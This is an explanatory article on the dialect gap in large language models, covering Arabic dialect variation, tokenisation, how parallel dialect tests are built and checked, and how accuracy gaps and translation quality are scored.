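# Dialect gaps in large language models: how they are measured and what explains them

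## Dialects, standard languages and how a model reads text

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text to continue text and answer questions. They often do worse when a question comes in a regional dialect than when the same question comes in the standard form of that language. Researchers call the difference the dialect gap, a term that Kantharuban, Vulić and Korhonen (2023), in *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages*, made current. Arabic shows how far apart two ways of putting the same thing can be. Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues (2024), in *AL-QASIDA*, print the sentence "I want to tell you something very good" in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA, the formal written language) and in the dialects of Egypt and Jordan:

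| Form of Arabic | Arabic script | Transliteration | Word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | أريد أن أخبرك بشيء جيد جداً | urīdu an ukhbiraka bi-shayʾ jayyid jiddan | I-want that I-inform-you of-thing good very |
| Egyptian | عايز اقلك حاجة كويسة أوي | ʿāyiz aʾullak ḥāga kwayyisa awi | wanting I-say-to-you thing good very |
| Jordanian | بدي قولك اشي كتير منيح | biddi ʾūlak ishi ktīr mnīḥ | my-wish I-say-to-you thing very good |

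The three versions share no written words. An Arabic speaker would still hear that some of the words are related, since Jordanian *ishi* ("thing") comes from the same word as MSA *shayʾ*, and both dialect versions use the verb "to say". But a language model receives only the spelling, which differs each time.

### Standard varieties, dialects and diglossia

Linguists use the word variety for any recognisable form of a language, partly because "dialect" sounds to many people like a lesser version. A standard variety is the one that schools, government and publishers back. A dialect is a variety that lacks this backing and belongs to a region or social group. The distinction has nothing to do with quality, and African American Vernacular English has grammatical rules just as Standard American English does. Dialects can also divide into sub-dialects within a single country. Egyptian Arabic,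 for example, includes Cairene, spoken in the capital, and Sa'idi, spoken in Upper Egypt. Where to stop dividing is partly a matter of convention. ISO 639-3, the international list of language codes, gives Sa'idi a separate code from Egyptian Arabic. Robinson and colleagues count 28 entries under Arabic in the list, including Modern Standard Arabic (MSA).

Many English speakers grow up with something close to the standard, but almost nobody grows up speaking Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). Arabic speakers learn their home dialect first and MSA later, mostly at school. In 1959 the linguist Charles Ferguson introduced the English word "diglossia" for a community's use of one variety for writing and formal occasions and another for ordinary talk. He noted that educated Arabs often claimed never to use the everyday variety, even though they used it constantly. A dialect gap in English is therefore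 mostly between groups of speakers, while in Arabic it is also between varieties that the same person uses, such as MSA for a report and dialect for a message to a cousin.

Arabic dialects have their own sounds, vocabulary and word-building patterns, so a model trained only on newswire will encounter dialect constructions that do not exist in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). In *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up*, Zaghouani (2026) looks back on twenty years of building language resources for Arabic and counts among the failures the idea that a dialect is an informal version of MSA. Researchers assumed that MSA tools would work on the dialects with some adaptation, and it took a decade to overturn that assumption.

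That is one researcher's retrospective judgement, but word counts are also available. *Impact of Diglossia on Word and Non-word Repetition among Language Impaired and Typically Developing Arabic Native Speaking Children* describes a study in which Saiegh-Haddad and Spolsky collected about 4,500 different words from five-year-olds who spoke a Palestinian dialect. Only 21.2% of the words had the same form in MSA, such as *daftar* ("notebook"). The rest split about evenly between recognisable relatives, such as *dahab* for MSA *dhahab* ("gold"), and words with a completely different form, such as *juzdān* for MSA *ḥaqība* ("bag"). These words reflect what small children talk about, and adults writing about politics or engineering probably share more vocabulary with MSA.

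### The dialect regions

Dialectologists usually sort the Arabic dialects into five broad regions: the Maghreb (North Africa west of Egypt), the Nile Valley (Egypt and Sudan), the Levant (Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and Palestine), the Gulf with the rest of the Arabian Peninsula, and Iraq. Researchers who test language models do not always follow this scheme. Robinson and colleagues, for instance, group countries into four regions, with no separate region for Iraq. The regions do not follow state borders, and neighbouring dialects blend into each other, so the same written sentence can be correct in Syrian, Jordanian and Palestinian Arabic.

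Arabic dialects from distant regions differ greatly. Robinson and colleagues cite an estimate by Bergman and Diab that Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic are about as mutually intelligible as Spanish and Romanian. Speakers also don't always understand each other equally well. North Africans tend to understand Egyptian and Levantine speech because they know it from films and television, while Egyptians report trouble understanding North African speech.

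*Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (Abo Mokh, Lynn and colleagues, 2026) includes an arithmetic question about an egg farm in MSA and five dialects, which gives some idea of where they differ. The Egyptian, Jordanian, Saudi and Emirati versions keep the MSA words for "farm" and "week", but the Moroccan version uses *firma*, from French, and *simana*, from French or Spanish. "How much" is *kam*, or close to it, in MSA, Egyptian, Saudi and Emirati, but *qaddēsh* in Jordanian and *shḥāl* in Moroccan.

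### Writing without a fixed spelling

The dialects have no official standard spelling. People write them mainly in messages and on social media, spelling words by ear or by analogy with MSA. *The Arabic Generality Score* (2025) gives the example of "heart", which is *qalb* in MSA but *ʾalb* in Beirut, where speakers replace the *q* with a catch in the throat. Writers there can spell the word as it sounds or keep the MSA *q*, and both spellings are normal.

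Longer words have more possible spellings. In their instructions to translators, Abo Mokh and colleagues reproduce a list of more than twenty spellings of a single Egyptian word, *mabiʾulhāsh* ("he does not say it"), with the number of Google results for each in September 2017. The most common spelling had about 26,000 results, another had about 13,000, and several had ten or fewer. The spellings differ in which letter represents the glottal stop, whether a shortened vowel is written, and whether the negative particle is separated from the verb. An Egyptian reader recognizes all of them as the same word, but a computer program processes them as more than twenty different strings, each rarer than the word itself.

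### Who is at ease in the standard variety

Arab children learn to read in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), which they do not speak. Most have had little contact with it before they start school, according to the World Bank's *Advancing Arabic Language Teaching and Learning* (2021). In *Diglossia and Orthographic Complexity as Multiplicative but not Additive Challenges in Arabic*, Asadi and Asli-Badarneh (2026) reviewed 29 studies of how native speakers learn to read and write. They conclude that the distance between the spoken variety and MSA and the difficulty of the script, which normally leaves out short vowels, compound each other, especially for beginners. Reduced reading fluency persists into adolescence. Abo Mokh and colleagues note that mathematics textbooks are in MSA, but teachers often explain the material in dialect.

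Advising people to ask again in MSA does not help those who never became comfortable in it. World Bank figures in FRED's *Literacy Rate, Adult Total for the Arab World* (2024) put adult literacy at 76.2% in 2023, which leaves nearly a quarter of adults unable to read MSA or anything else. In *Illiteracy in the Arab countries*, bin Youssef (2023) counted nearly 70 million illiterate people aged 15 and over in 2020, about 62% of them women. The World Bank's *New Path to Address MENA Learning Crisis Through Advancing Arabic Language Teaching* (2021) reports that more than half of children in the Middle East and North Africa cannot read and understand a text suited to their age by the time they are ten. The Arab League's educational organisation, ALECSO, wants AI learning platforms for adults that simplify concepts by using local dialects, but models tend to be weaker in dialect. Literacy figures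 are an imperfect guide to who is affected by this weakness, because people who cannot read at all cannot type a question in dialect either, and can use a language model only through speech or another person. A gap in written tests bears most directly on people who can read and write but find MSA hard.

### How developers make a language model

Developers first fit a tokeniser, then pre-train the model, then post-train it. Dialect can be rare at any of these points, with different consequences.

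A language model processes text as tokens, units that are often pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. A program called the tokeniser cuts text into these units, and developers build its vocabulary from a text collection before training the model. The tokenisers of the GPT, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use byte-pair encoding. In its simplest form, this method starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in the collection, and joins that pair into a new unit. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches a size that the developers have chosen. In English text, *i* and *n* might join early, then *in* and *g*, and much later *build* and *ing*. Frequent words end up as one token, and rare words stay in pieces. The vocabulary then stays fixed, and the tokeniser applies the same joins to any text it receives.

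Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, illustrates the result with two spellings of one English word:

| Spelling | Tokens | Number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| building | building | 1 |
| buildin' | build + in + ' | 3 |

In this illustration, the model receives one number for the first spelling and three for the second, though real tokenisers may cut the second spelling differently. Nothing in those numbers indicates that the two spellings stand for the same word, so the model has to learn that from examples.

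The choice of text collection clearly affects a tokeniser's vocabulary. *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (2025) compared tokenisers built from different sources. The one built from Wikipedia had tokens for "Retrieved", a word common in Wikipedia's footnotes, and for "arliament", which is "Parliament" without its first letter. The one built from Twitter had tokens for runs of emoji and for "BTS", a Korean pop group.

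Pre-training comes next and takes in by far the most text. As the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, the model begins with random parameters (the numbers that determine its output) and trains on large text collections. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary as the possible next one, and the training program checks how much probability went to the token that actually follows. The penalty for a whole text is the average

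loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(next token | tokens so far)

where *N* is the number of predictions. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.61. Training then shifts the parameters slightly so that the loss falls, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A common standard word gets a great many of these corrections, while an unusual dialect spelling may get a handful.

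Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, divides post-training into two phases. In the first, the model is trained on instructions with example answers. In the second, people choose which answers they prefer, a separate reward model is trained to predict those preferences, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

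All this depends on material that people have written or labelled. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a test of Saudi dialect, notes that Arabic has far more of this material in MSA than in the dialects. Robinson and colleagues suspect that pre-training data contains text in many dialects, whereas post-training favours a formal register. If they are right, a model could be trained on a dialect early on and then be trained as an assistant mostly in MSA.

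### Two explanations that are hard to pull apart

The dialect gap has two usual explanations. One is that the training data contained too little of the dialect for the model to learn it well. The other is unfavourable tokenisation, in which the tokeniser splits dialect words into more pieces, or less useful ones, than standard words, and so gives the model worse input.

The two explanations overlap, because the tokeniser is itself fitted to text in which dialect is rare. Suppose that a standard word occurs 10,000 times in a collection and its dialect counterpart ten times. The standard word will probably become a single token, which then appears thousands of times in pre-training. The dialect word stays in pieces, and that sequence of pieces appears ten times. The imbalance is worse in Arabic, because the ten occurrences may be split among four spellings. A finding that models score lower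 on dialects whose sentences take more tokens would therefore fit both explanations. Yang writes that researchers commonly assume that uneven tokenisation causes the poorer performance, but that it remains an open question whether the bias starts there.

To separate the effect of the tokeniser from that of the training data, an experimenter has to change one and hold the other constant. One way is to give a trained model the same text split into single characters, which leaves its training data unchanged. Another is to add dialect text to the training data and keep the tokeniser. Neither method separates the two effects perfectly. A model trained with one set of tokens may handle any other less well, so splitting the text differently can also lower its scores in the standard variety. The experimenter therefore has to compare the gap between the dialect and the standard variety before and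 after the change, not just the dialect score.

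## How to build a test in which only the dialect changes

A model may score differently on Egyptian tweets than on news in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) because of subject, text length or question difficulty, as well as dialect. To isolate the dialect, researchers use a parallel test, in which each item has the same meaning in every variety. But changing the dialect nearly always changes something else too, and how much depends on how the researchers made the test.

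### Which varieties, and how finely divided

Keleg and Magdy (2023), in *Arabic Dialect Identification under Scrutiny*, distinguish three levels of Arabic dialect: five major regions, more than 20 countries and more than 100 cities. Regions are the cheapest to cover, but a broad label can hide large differences. MADAR, a collection of parallel sentences that Bouamor, Habash and colleagues (2018), in *The MADAR Arabic Dialect Corpus and Lexicon*, describe, goes down to 25 cities. Here is "This room is too small" in MSA and five of the city dialects:

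| Variety | Arabic script | Transliteration | Word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | هذه الغرفة صغيرة جدا | hādhihi l-ghurfa ṣaghīra jiddan | this the-room small very |
| Cairo | الأوضة دي صغيرة أوي | il-ōḍa di ṣughayyara awi | the-room this small very |
| Alexandria | الأوضة دى صغيرة جدا | il-ōḍa di ṣughayyara giddan | the-room this small very |
| Aswan | الأوضة دي صغيرة خالص | il-ōḍa di ṣughayyara khāliṣ | the-room this small very |
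| Riyadh | الغرفة صغيرة جدا | al-ghurfa ṣaghīra jiddan | the-room small very |
| Jeddah | الغرفة دي مرا صغيرة | al-ghurfa di marra ṣaghīra | the-room this very small |

A test of "Saudi Arabic" could contain either of the last two sentences, and the one from Riyadh is MSA with a word missing. The three Egyptian sentences differ mainly in the word for "very". But Bouamor and colleagues also compiled a dictionary of the city dialects that lists *awi*, *giddan* and *khāliṣ* for both Cairo and Alexandria, so the two translators chose different words that are used in both cities. Anyone comparing cities therefore needs many sentences, and preferably several translators per city.

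### Where the dialect text comes from

The MADAR sentences come from a phrasebook-style collection for tourists. Native speakers from each of the 25 cities translated 2,000 of them, and translators in Doha, Beirut, Cairo, Tunis and Rabat translated another 10,000. They worked from English or French rather than Arabic because translators tend to reuse words from the source. In an earlier collection, translators had started from Egyptian sentences, and their versions in every other dialect looked unusually Egyptian. *Low Resourced Machine Translation via Morpho-syntactic Modeling* (2017) calls this priming. Starting from English creates a smaller problem, because English "you" doesn't show whether it refers to a man, a woman or a group. Bouamor and colleagues told translators to use the masculine singular wherever the source left the choice open, which keeps the versions comparable but makes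 some of them less natural.

MADAR sentences average 6.5 words, and their only right answer is a translation. To test knowledge or reasoning, researchers usually translate an existing exam. For *DIALECTALARABICMMLU*, Altakrori, Habash and colleagues (2025) had 3,135 multiple-choice questions in 32 subjects translated into Syrian, Egyptian, Emirati, Saudi and Moroccan Arabic. The questions came from a corrected version of MMLU, a widely used English test. One person translated each question, a second accepted or rejected the translation, and a team leader settled disputes and spot-checked the accepted translations. The researchers banned machine translation and asked for wording that would suit a conversation with a friend. The advantage is that every version of a question has the same known answer. But people rarely discuss subjects such as virology or professional law with friends, so the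 questions use dialect in an unusual setting.

Machine translation makes larger tests affordable. In *AraDiCE*, Mousi, Durrani and colleagues (2024) used Google Translate to turn English tests into MSA, then trained their own system to turn MSA into Egyptian and Levantine. Thirty-two native speakers corrected about 45,000 items, nearly three times as many as the 15,675 dialect questions of Altakrori and colleagues. To save time and money, only one person corrected each item, and expert translators reviewed a random sample. Mousi and colleagues acknowledge that machine translation can introduce biases that are hard to remove by editing. One likely bias is towards MSA, because a corrector has little reason to replace an MSA word that is understandable and not wrong. Researchers still often begin with MSA, as Bhatti and Alam do in *Beyond MCQ* for a test of cultural knowledge.

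For English, a program can rewrite the standard text by rule. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) does this with 189 rules based on a linguists' atlas of English dialect grammar. One rule removes the ending from "speaks", as in "He speak English", and another turns "There's some food in the fridge" into "It's some food in the fridge". The program applies a dialect's obligatory features every time, its rare ones 30% of the time and those in between 60%. Researchers can convert almost any English test this way without paying translators. They can also switch on a single rule to see whether that feature alone changes the score, which is hard to do with ordinary translations. For Sa'idi Arabic, researchers have built similar pairs of texts that differ in only one feature.

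The rules change grammar but not vocabulary, so the result is only a partial dialect. Errors also add up when a question is changed in several places. Native speakers checked 92 of the rules and found 74 of them more than 95% accurate, yet they accepted only 82.7% of the rewritten questions in Chicano English and 66.1% in Indian English. The program makes more changes per question in Indian English, and if a question needs eight independent changes that are each 95% reliable, the chance that it contains no mistake is only about 66%. In Chicano English, the program changed too little. After native speakers had corrected the questions, fewer than one in five differed from the standard version, so a model that lost ten points on the questions that differed would lose less than two on the whole test.

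Text that speakers wrote unprompted avoids these translation problems. Robinson and colleagues used tweets and song lyrics alongside translated sentences. Such text has no standard counterpart, however, and its dialect labels can be wrong. Some singers perform in a dialect other than their own, so a native speaker had to clean the lyrics by hand. Researchers often label tweets by the writer's location, so tweets by an Egyptian living in Kuwait are labelled Kuwaiti. One way to supply the missing counterpart is to rewrite the dialect text in the standard variety. Yang used tweets in African American Vernacular English that people had rewritten in Standard American English. The dialect text stays authentic even if the rewriters departed from its meaning.

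### Checking the translations

To check their translations, Altakrori and colleagues had native speakers rate 32 questions per dialect from 1 (incorrect) to 5 (very good). Average ratings were between 4 and 5 for almost every dialect, with Emirati lowest at 3.94, and about 5% of the translations contained inaccuracies. The Emirati text included Saudi words, and some Syrian translators had conveyed the general idea instead of the original wording, so the teams revised both dialects. But the check covered only about 1% of the questions, and remaining problems are easy to find. The English question "Do traits change with age?" became, in Syrian, a question about whether "the features of a human being" change. A model that gets the Syrian version wrong may have failed because of the vaguer noun, not the dialect.

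The translators' backgrounds also matter. Altakrori and colleagues wanted native speakers as reviewers, but their table of annotators lists three native speakers of Syrian Arabic for the Saudi text and three Palestinians for the Emirati text. The researchers report that annotators working outside their native dialect had lived in the country concerned for 13 to 24 years.

Yang checked meaning automatically with an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers. Identical texts score 1, and unrelated texts averaged 0.41. Rule-written dialect scored above 0.98 against its standard original, and the tweets scored 0.92 against their rewrites. These scores are good evidence against gross mismatches, but the check cannot catch a subtle change in a question, and the embedding model may itself be weaker on dialect. Based on the scores, rule-written dialect also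 seems to stay closer to the standard than real dialect does.

Another useful check is to count how many words two versions share. Altakrori and colleagues used Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = (words in both A and B) / (words in A or B or both)

Two vocabularies of 100 words with 50 in common have a similarity of 50/150, or 0.33. In the exam questions, the similarity to MSA was as follows:

| Dialect | Similarity to MSA |
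|---|---|
| Saudi | 0.70 |
| Emirati | 0.61 |
| Egyptian | 0.59 |
| Syrian | 0.51 |
| Moroccan | 0.41 |

Bouamor and colleagues had measured shared vocabulary in the MADAR travel sentences with the overlap coefficient, which normally divides the number of shared words by the size of the smaller vocabulary. In the example above, it would be 50/100, or 0.5. The overlap coefficient can never be lower than Jaccard similarity for the same two word lists, yet the MADAR results were far lower than those for the exam questions. Muscat was closest to MSA at 37.5%, and Sfax in Tunisia was furthest away at about 12%. Even Moroccan exam questions had more in common with MSA than any city's travel phrases did. The two teams prepared their texts differently, which may explain some of the gap, but subject matter is probably the main reason, since dialect speakers take most of their technical vocabulary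 from MSA.

The order of the dialects changed as well. Altakrori and colleagues compared their results with those of Salameh, Bouamor and Habash (2018), whose *Fine-Grained Arabic Dialect Identification* used travel phrases and found Saudi much further from MSA and Moroccan relatively close. Altakrori and colleagues suggest that their more technical questions explain the difference. That may be right, but technical terms should bring every dialect closer to MSA, and it is less clear why they would move Saudi from far away to closest. Another possible explanation is that Syrians translated the Saudi version, and they may have fallen back on MSA when unsure of a dialect that was not their own. The instructions also allowed translators to unhide a column with the MSA version. In the Saudi version of the question about traits, the question itself differs from the MSA only in lacking the opening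 question word, although the answer options do contain dialect words. A Saudi speaker might put it that way. Without Saudi translations by Saudis, nobody can tell how much each explanation contributes.

How much a dialect differs from Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) depends on the subject. A small performance gap on exam questions may mean only that the questions barely changed between MSA and the dialect, so it is weak evidence about how a model handles a request for directions.

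### How a careful test can still mislead

Researchers who try to avoid MSA can make their text unnaturally dialectal. Altakrori and colleagues told translators not to invent terms to make a sentence "appear dialectal", and to accept one that resembled MSA if it sounded natural. Other methods exaggerate dialect differences by design. Some researchers collect tweets by searching for distinctive dialect words, which leaves out tweets without them. For the song lyrics, Robinson and colleagues had their annotator choose lines that highlighted the differences between dialects. That is reasonable for testing whether a model can tell dialects apart, but it probably overstates the difficulty of an average message.

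Versions can also differ in length. *A Parallel Multi-Dialect Arabic Dependency Treebank* (2026) covers 1,000 MADAR sentences, which total 7,958 words in MSA and between 5,236 and 5,950 in each of five city dialects. Part of the difference comes from what counts as a word. Once the annotators split off attached particles, the MSA version is only 4% to 20% longer. Researchers who compare costs or per-word scores still have to account for the remaining difference.

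Free spelling is harder to deal with. Altakrori and colleagues let translators spell as they normally would, which is realistic but means that a low score may reflect unusual spelling as much as the dialect's words or grammar. *Exploiting Dialect Identification in Automatic Dialectal Text Normalization* (2024) describes a corpus that can be used to separate the two. It contains 10,000 MADAR sentences from five cities, each in its original spelling and in CODA, a set of spelling conventions for Arabic dialects. If a model does better on the CODA version, spelling was part of the problem. Spelling also affects tests in which the model writes. Jon, Bondok and Bojar (2026) warn in *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* that comparing a model's output with a single human translation can seriously undervalue correct dialect.

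The model's training data may also have included the test, a problem known as contamination. Jon and colleagues could not find out whether the models they evaluated on MADAR had been trained on it, which they call a major shortcoming. In a parallel test, the effect depends on which versions were in the training data. MMLU has been public in English since 2020, and Mousi and colleagues mention two earlier translations into MSA, but the dialect versions by Altakrori and colleagues are from 2025. A model trained in between could have memorised answers in English or MSA only, which would make its dialect gap look larger than it is. If the training data included all versions, the gap could look smaller. New, unpublished questions avoid the problem.

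### Sentences that belong to several dialects

In the MADAR collection, "Where is the station?" has the same translation in twelve countries, from Tunisia to Oman. After merging cities in the same country, Keleg and Magdy found that at least 9.6% of the sentences in its 25-city part were word-for-word identical in two or more countries. The share of sentences valid in several dialects must be higher, because a translator writes down only one of the possible versions.

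This causes trouble whenever a test gives each sentence a single dialect label. Suppose that 40% of sentences are valid in two dialects. Even a perfect classifier can only guess which of the two labels the researchers chose, so it will be right on the other 60% and on half of the 40%, for a total of 80%. In general,

highest expected accuracy = P₁ + P₂/2 + P₃/3 + …

where P₁ is the percentage of sentences valid in one dialect only, P₂ the percentage valid in two, and so on.

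To see how much this matters, Keleg and Magdy trained a classifier on tweets from 18 countries and tested it on another set, where it chose the expected country only 50.7% of the time. They then showed 490 of its supposed errors to native speakers of the dialects it had chosen. The speakers accepted 325 (66%) as valid in their own dialect, including 97 of 132 for Saudi Arabic and 17 of 42 for Algerian. The exact share is uncertain because one person judged each dialect and, as Keleg and Magdy note, annotators tend to claim too many sentences for their native dialect. But even a considerably lower share would mean that the classifier was much more accurate than its score indicated. *Arabic Dialect Identification in the Wild* (2020), which introduced the test tweets, also found that most confusion was between neighbouring dialects, especially in the Gulf.

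Dialects are easier to identify in longer texts. Salameh and colleagues identified a speaker's city 67.9% of the time from sentences averaging 7 words, and more than 90% of the time from 16 words. Keleg and Magdy recommend asking speakers of each dialect whether a sentence is valid in theirs, and allowing it several labels. The same caution applies to tests that use a classifier to decide whether a model answered in the right dialect.

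### A checklist for judging a test

- Find out which city or country the dialect text represents, and whether the translators and reviewers grew up speaking that dialect.
- Check which language they translated from. If it was MSA, expect the dialect text to lean towards it.
- Read twenty items side by side, with a native speaker if possible. Look for changes in meaning, leftover MSA and forced dialect.
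- Look for the share of items that differ between versions, and for the gap on those items alone.
- Ask whether people would use dialect for the subject, and do not apply results from exams to everyday conversation.
- See how the researchers handled spelling, and whether they counted valid alternatives as errors.
- Compare the publication date of each version with the model's training period.
- If the test uses dialect labels, check whether a sentence can have more than one.

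## How to score the gap

Researchers can work out several different gaps from the same set of answers. Take an invented example in which a model answers 1,000 four-option questions in a standard variety and then in a dialect:

| | Right in dialect | Wrong in dialect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in standard | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| Wrong in standard | 50 | 350 | 400 |
| Total | 550 | 450 | 1,000 |

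The model scores 60% in the standard variety (S) and 55% in the dialect (D). It gets 50% right in both (B), and random guessing would get 25% (G). These numbers give four measures of the gap:

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | S − D | 5 points |
| Relative loss | (S − D) / S | 8.3% |
| Loss above chance | (S − D) / (S − G) | 14.3% |
| Conditional loss | (S − B) / S | 16.7% |

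### What the four figures mean

The raw gap is closest to what a dialect speaker would notice, since a gap of five points means five more wrong answers per hundred questions. The relative loss divides the gap by the model's score in the standard variety, so five points count for more when that score is 20% than when it is 80%. The relative loss can mislead near the top of the scale, where a fall from 95% to 90% is a loss of only 5.3% but doubles the number of errors.

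The loss above chance leaves out the 250 questions that guessing would get right anyway. This matters most when there are few options. On yes/no questions, a fall from 60% to 55% halves the model's advantage over guessing. But for a model that barely beats guessing, a one-point change in accuracy can change the figure greatly.

The conditional loss is the share of questions answered correctly in the standard variety that the model gets wrong in dialect. It doesn't count the 50 questions the model got wrong in the standard variety but right in dialect, so it can never be smaller than the relative loss. Calculating it requires the results for each question, whereas the other three measures require only two published scores.

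*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports both figures for English questions that Multi-VALUE rewrote by rule. The small model Gemma 2B got 34.1% of MMLU questions right in both Standard American English and Singaporean English, a raw gap of zero. Its conditional loss was 21.6%. The model lost roughly 850 right answers in Singaporean English and gained about as many. Pan and colleagues focus on the conditional loss because it picks out questions that a model can answer in the standard variety but not in dialect. But a model that scores 34.1% on four-option questions must be guessing much of the time, so some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses.

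Both scores also have to cover the same questions. Pan and colleagues scored each dialect only on the questions that the program had changed, but compared it with a Standard American English score on a larger set. For GPT-4o mini in Chicano English, this gave a raw gap of 6.1 points and a conditional loss of 4.8%. The raw gap cannot be larger than the conditional loss when both scores cover the same questions, so the 6,772 changed questions must have been harder than the full set of 11,672 even in Standard American English.

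### Testing whether the gap is more than chance

In the invented example, the model was right twice or wrong twice on 850 questions, and these add nothing to the gap. McNemar's test uses only the other 150. If the dialect made no difference, right answers would turn wrong about as often as wrong answers turned right, so one would expect about 75 of each. The test measures how far the real numbers are from an even split:

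χ² = (lost − gained)² / (lost + gained) = (100 − 50)² / (100 + 50) = 16.7

The test value of 16.7 matches the conditional loss of 16.7% only by coincidence. If the dialect made no difference, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time, and one of 16.7 or more about once in 20,000 tests. The same raw gap of five points could come from 300 lost answers and 250 gained ones, but the value would be only 4.5, which is much weaker evidence.

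It also helps to give a margin of error. With 100 answers lost and 50 gained, the 95% interval for the raw gap runs from 2.6 to 7.4 points. Treating the two versions as unrelated tests would widen it to 0.7 to 9.3 points, losing much of the benefit of a parallel test. For more than two versions, such as MSA and five dialects, Cochran's Q test extends McNemar's test. It is a sensible first step because twenty separate comparisons will produce about one "significant" result by chance.

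A significant result doesn't show why the answers changed. The cause could be the dialect, a mistranslation, or just the rewording of the question.

### Harmless rewording as a baseline

A model gets some answers right by guessing, and any change of wording may turn those answers wrong. Suppose the model in the example knows 467 of the answers and guesses the other 533. A quarter of the guesses, about 133, are right, for a total of 600. Now someone rewords every question within the standard variety without changing its meaning, and the model guesses again. About 100 of its 133 lucky answers turn wrong, and about 100 of its 400 wrong answers turn right. The score is still 60%, but the conditional loss is 16.7%, the same loss the dialect seemed to cause.

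Real models do not make a fresh guess each time, so the true figure is probably lower, but it has to be measured. If rewording made the model miss 60 of the 600 questions it had answered correctly, the baseline would be a conditional loss of 10%, and about 6.7 points would be attributable to the dialect.

Rewording alone can change many answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a model paraphrase questions from four English tests and discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning. They then compared 13 models' answers to the original questions with each model's most common result across the paraphrases. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Llama 3 8B scored 28.8% on both the originals and the paraphrases, but 21.1% of the answers it had originally got right became wrong. Larger models were more consistent, with 5.8% of GPT-4.1's right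 answers becoming wrong on the same test.

The raw gap is safer, because gains and losses cancel out, but it needs a baseline too. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all 13 models scored lower on the paraphrases than on the original wording, by an average of 3.3 to 6.4 points. A five-point dialect gap on such a test might therefore have nothing to do with dialect. Faulty paraphrases may explain some of the drop, since human checkers agreed that the meaning was the same in only 92% to 98% of cases, but dialect translations contain mistakes as well.

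A good design tests the dialect and other rewordings side by side. Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) did this in *Say It Another Way*, rewriting MMLU questions in African American English, with synonyms, with different prepositions, in a more formal style, and with active and passive swapped. They also tested free paraphrases, which changed the accuracy of nine models by between −2.9% and +3.8% in relative terms. Changes within single subjects could be larger. For example, swapping active and passive lowered Gemma 3 12B's accuracy in abstract algebra by nearly 12%. One weakness is that the researchers kept the original sentence whenever no rewrite passed their checks. If that happened more often for one type of rewrite than for another, the comparison is uneven.

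Researchers have produced rewordings in several ways. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes using a translation program to translate a political questionnaire into German and back. An apparent difference of 2.1 points between languages in GPT-3.5's economic views then disappeared, although the rewording did not simply shrink the other differences. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), a model reworded each question five times while the answer options stayed in their original order. For an Arabic test translated from English, the best control would probably be a second, independent translation into MSA. It would go through the same process as the dialect version and pick up similar errors, so the main remaining difference would be the dialect.

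### Scoring translations

A translation has many right versions, so researchers need a different kind of score. BLEU and chrF both measure overlap with a reference, a translation written by a person. BLEU takes the share of single words in the model's output that also occur in the reference (p₁), then does the same for runs of two, three and four words:

BLEU = length penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

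BLEU's brevity penalty lowers the score of output shorter than the reference. chrF compares runs of one to six characters instead of runs of words, and measures how much of the output appears in the reference and how much of the reference appears in the output. Both scores usually appear on a scale from 0 to 100.

Free spelling upsets these counts. Aepli, Amrhein and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Translation Metrics on Dialects Without Standard Orthography*, give an example from Swiss German, which has no standard spelling either. If the first sentence below is the reference, the other two get these scores, with punctuation left out:

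| Sentence | Meaning | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sechs Mitarbeiter si wäge Verletzige behandlet worde | Six staff were treated for injuries | reference | reference |
| Sächs Mitarbeiter sy wäg Verletzige behandlet worde | The same | 0 | 81 |
| Sechs Mitarbeiter si wäge Verletzige beschtraft worde | Six staff were punished because of injuries | 64 | 81 |

The correct translation gets a BLEU score of 0 because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference. Researchers normally pool a whole test set, which makes such extreme scores rare, but the bias remains. chrF penalizes spelling differences less, but here it does not distinguish a correct sentence from one that says the staff were punished.

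Aepli and colleagues built many such triples and counted how often a metric's scores for the two correct spellings differed less than its scores for a correct and an incorrect meaning. This was true of BLEU for 13.5% of the Bern-dialect triples and 19.4% of the Zurich-dialect triples. The best metric, which they had trained further on Swiss German, reached only 32.0% and 34.7%. The metrics were considerably better at ranking whole translation systems, where errors on single sentences partly average out.

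Arabic translation has the same problem. Jon and colleagues merged variants of the same Arabic letter before scoring, which removes the simplest spelling differences but not differences in word choice. GPT-4.1 mini still scored only 23.6 BLEU for Egyptian. Yet a sample of 100 of its Egyptian translations, rated by hand, averaged 96.3 out of 100 for accuracy and 96.0 for dialect. A low BLEU score for a dialect is therefore weak evidence of bad translation.

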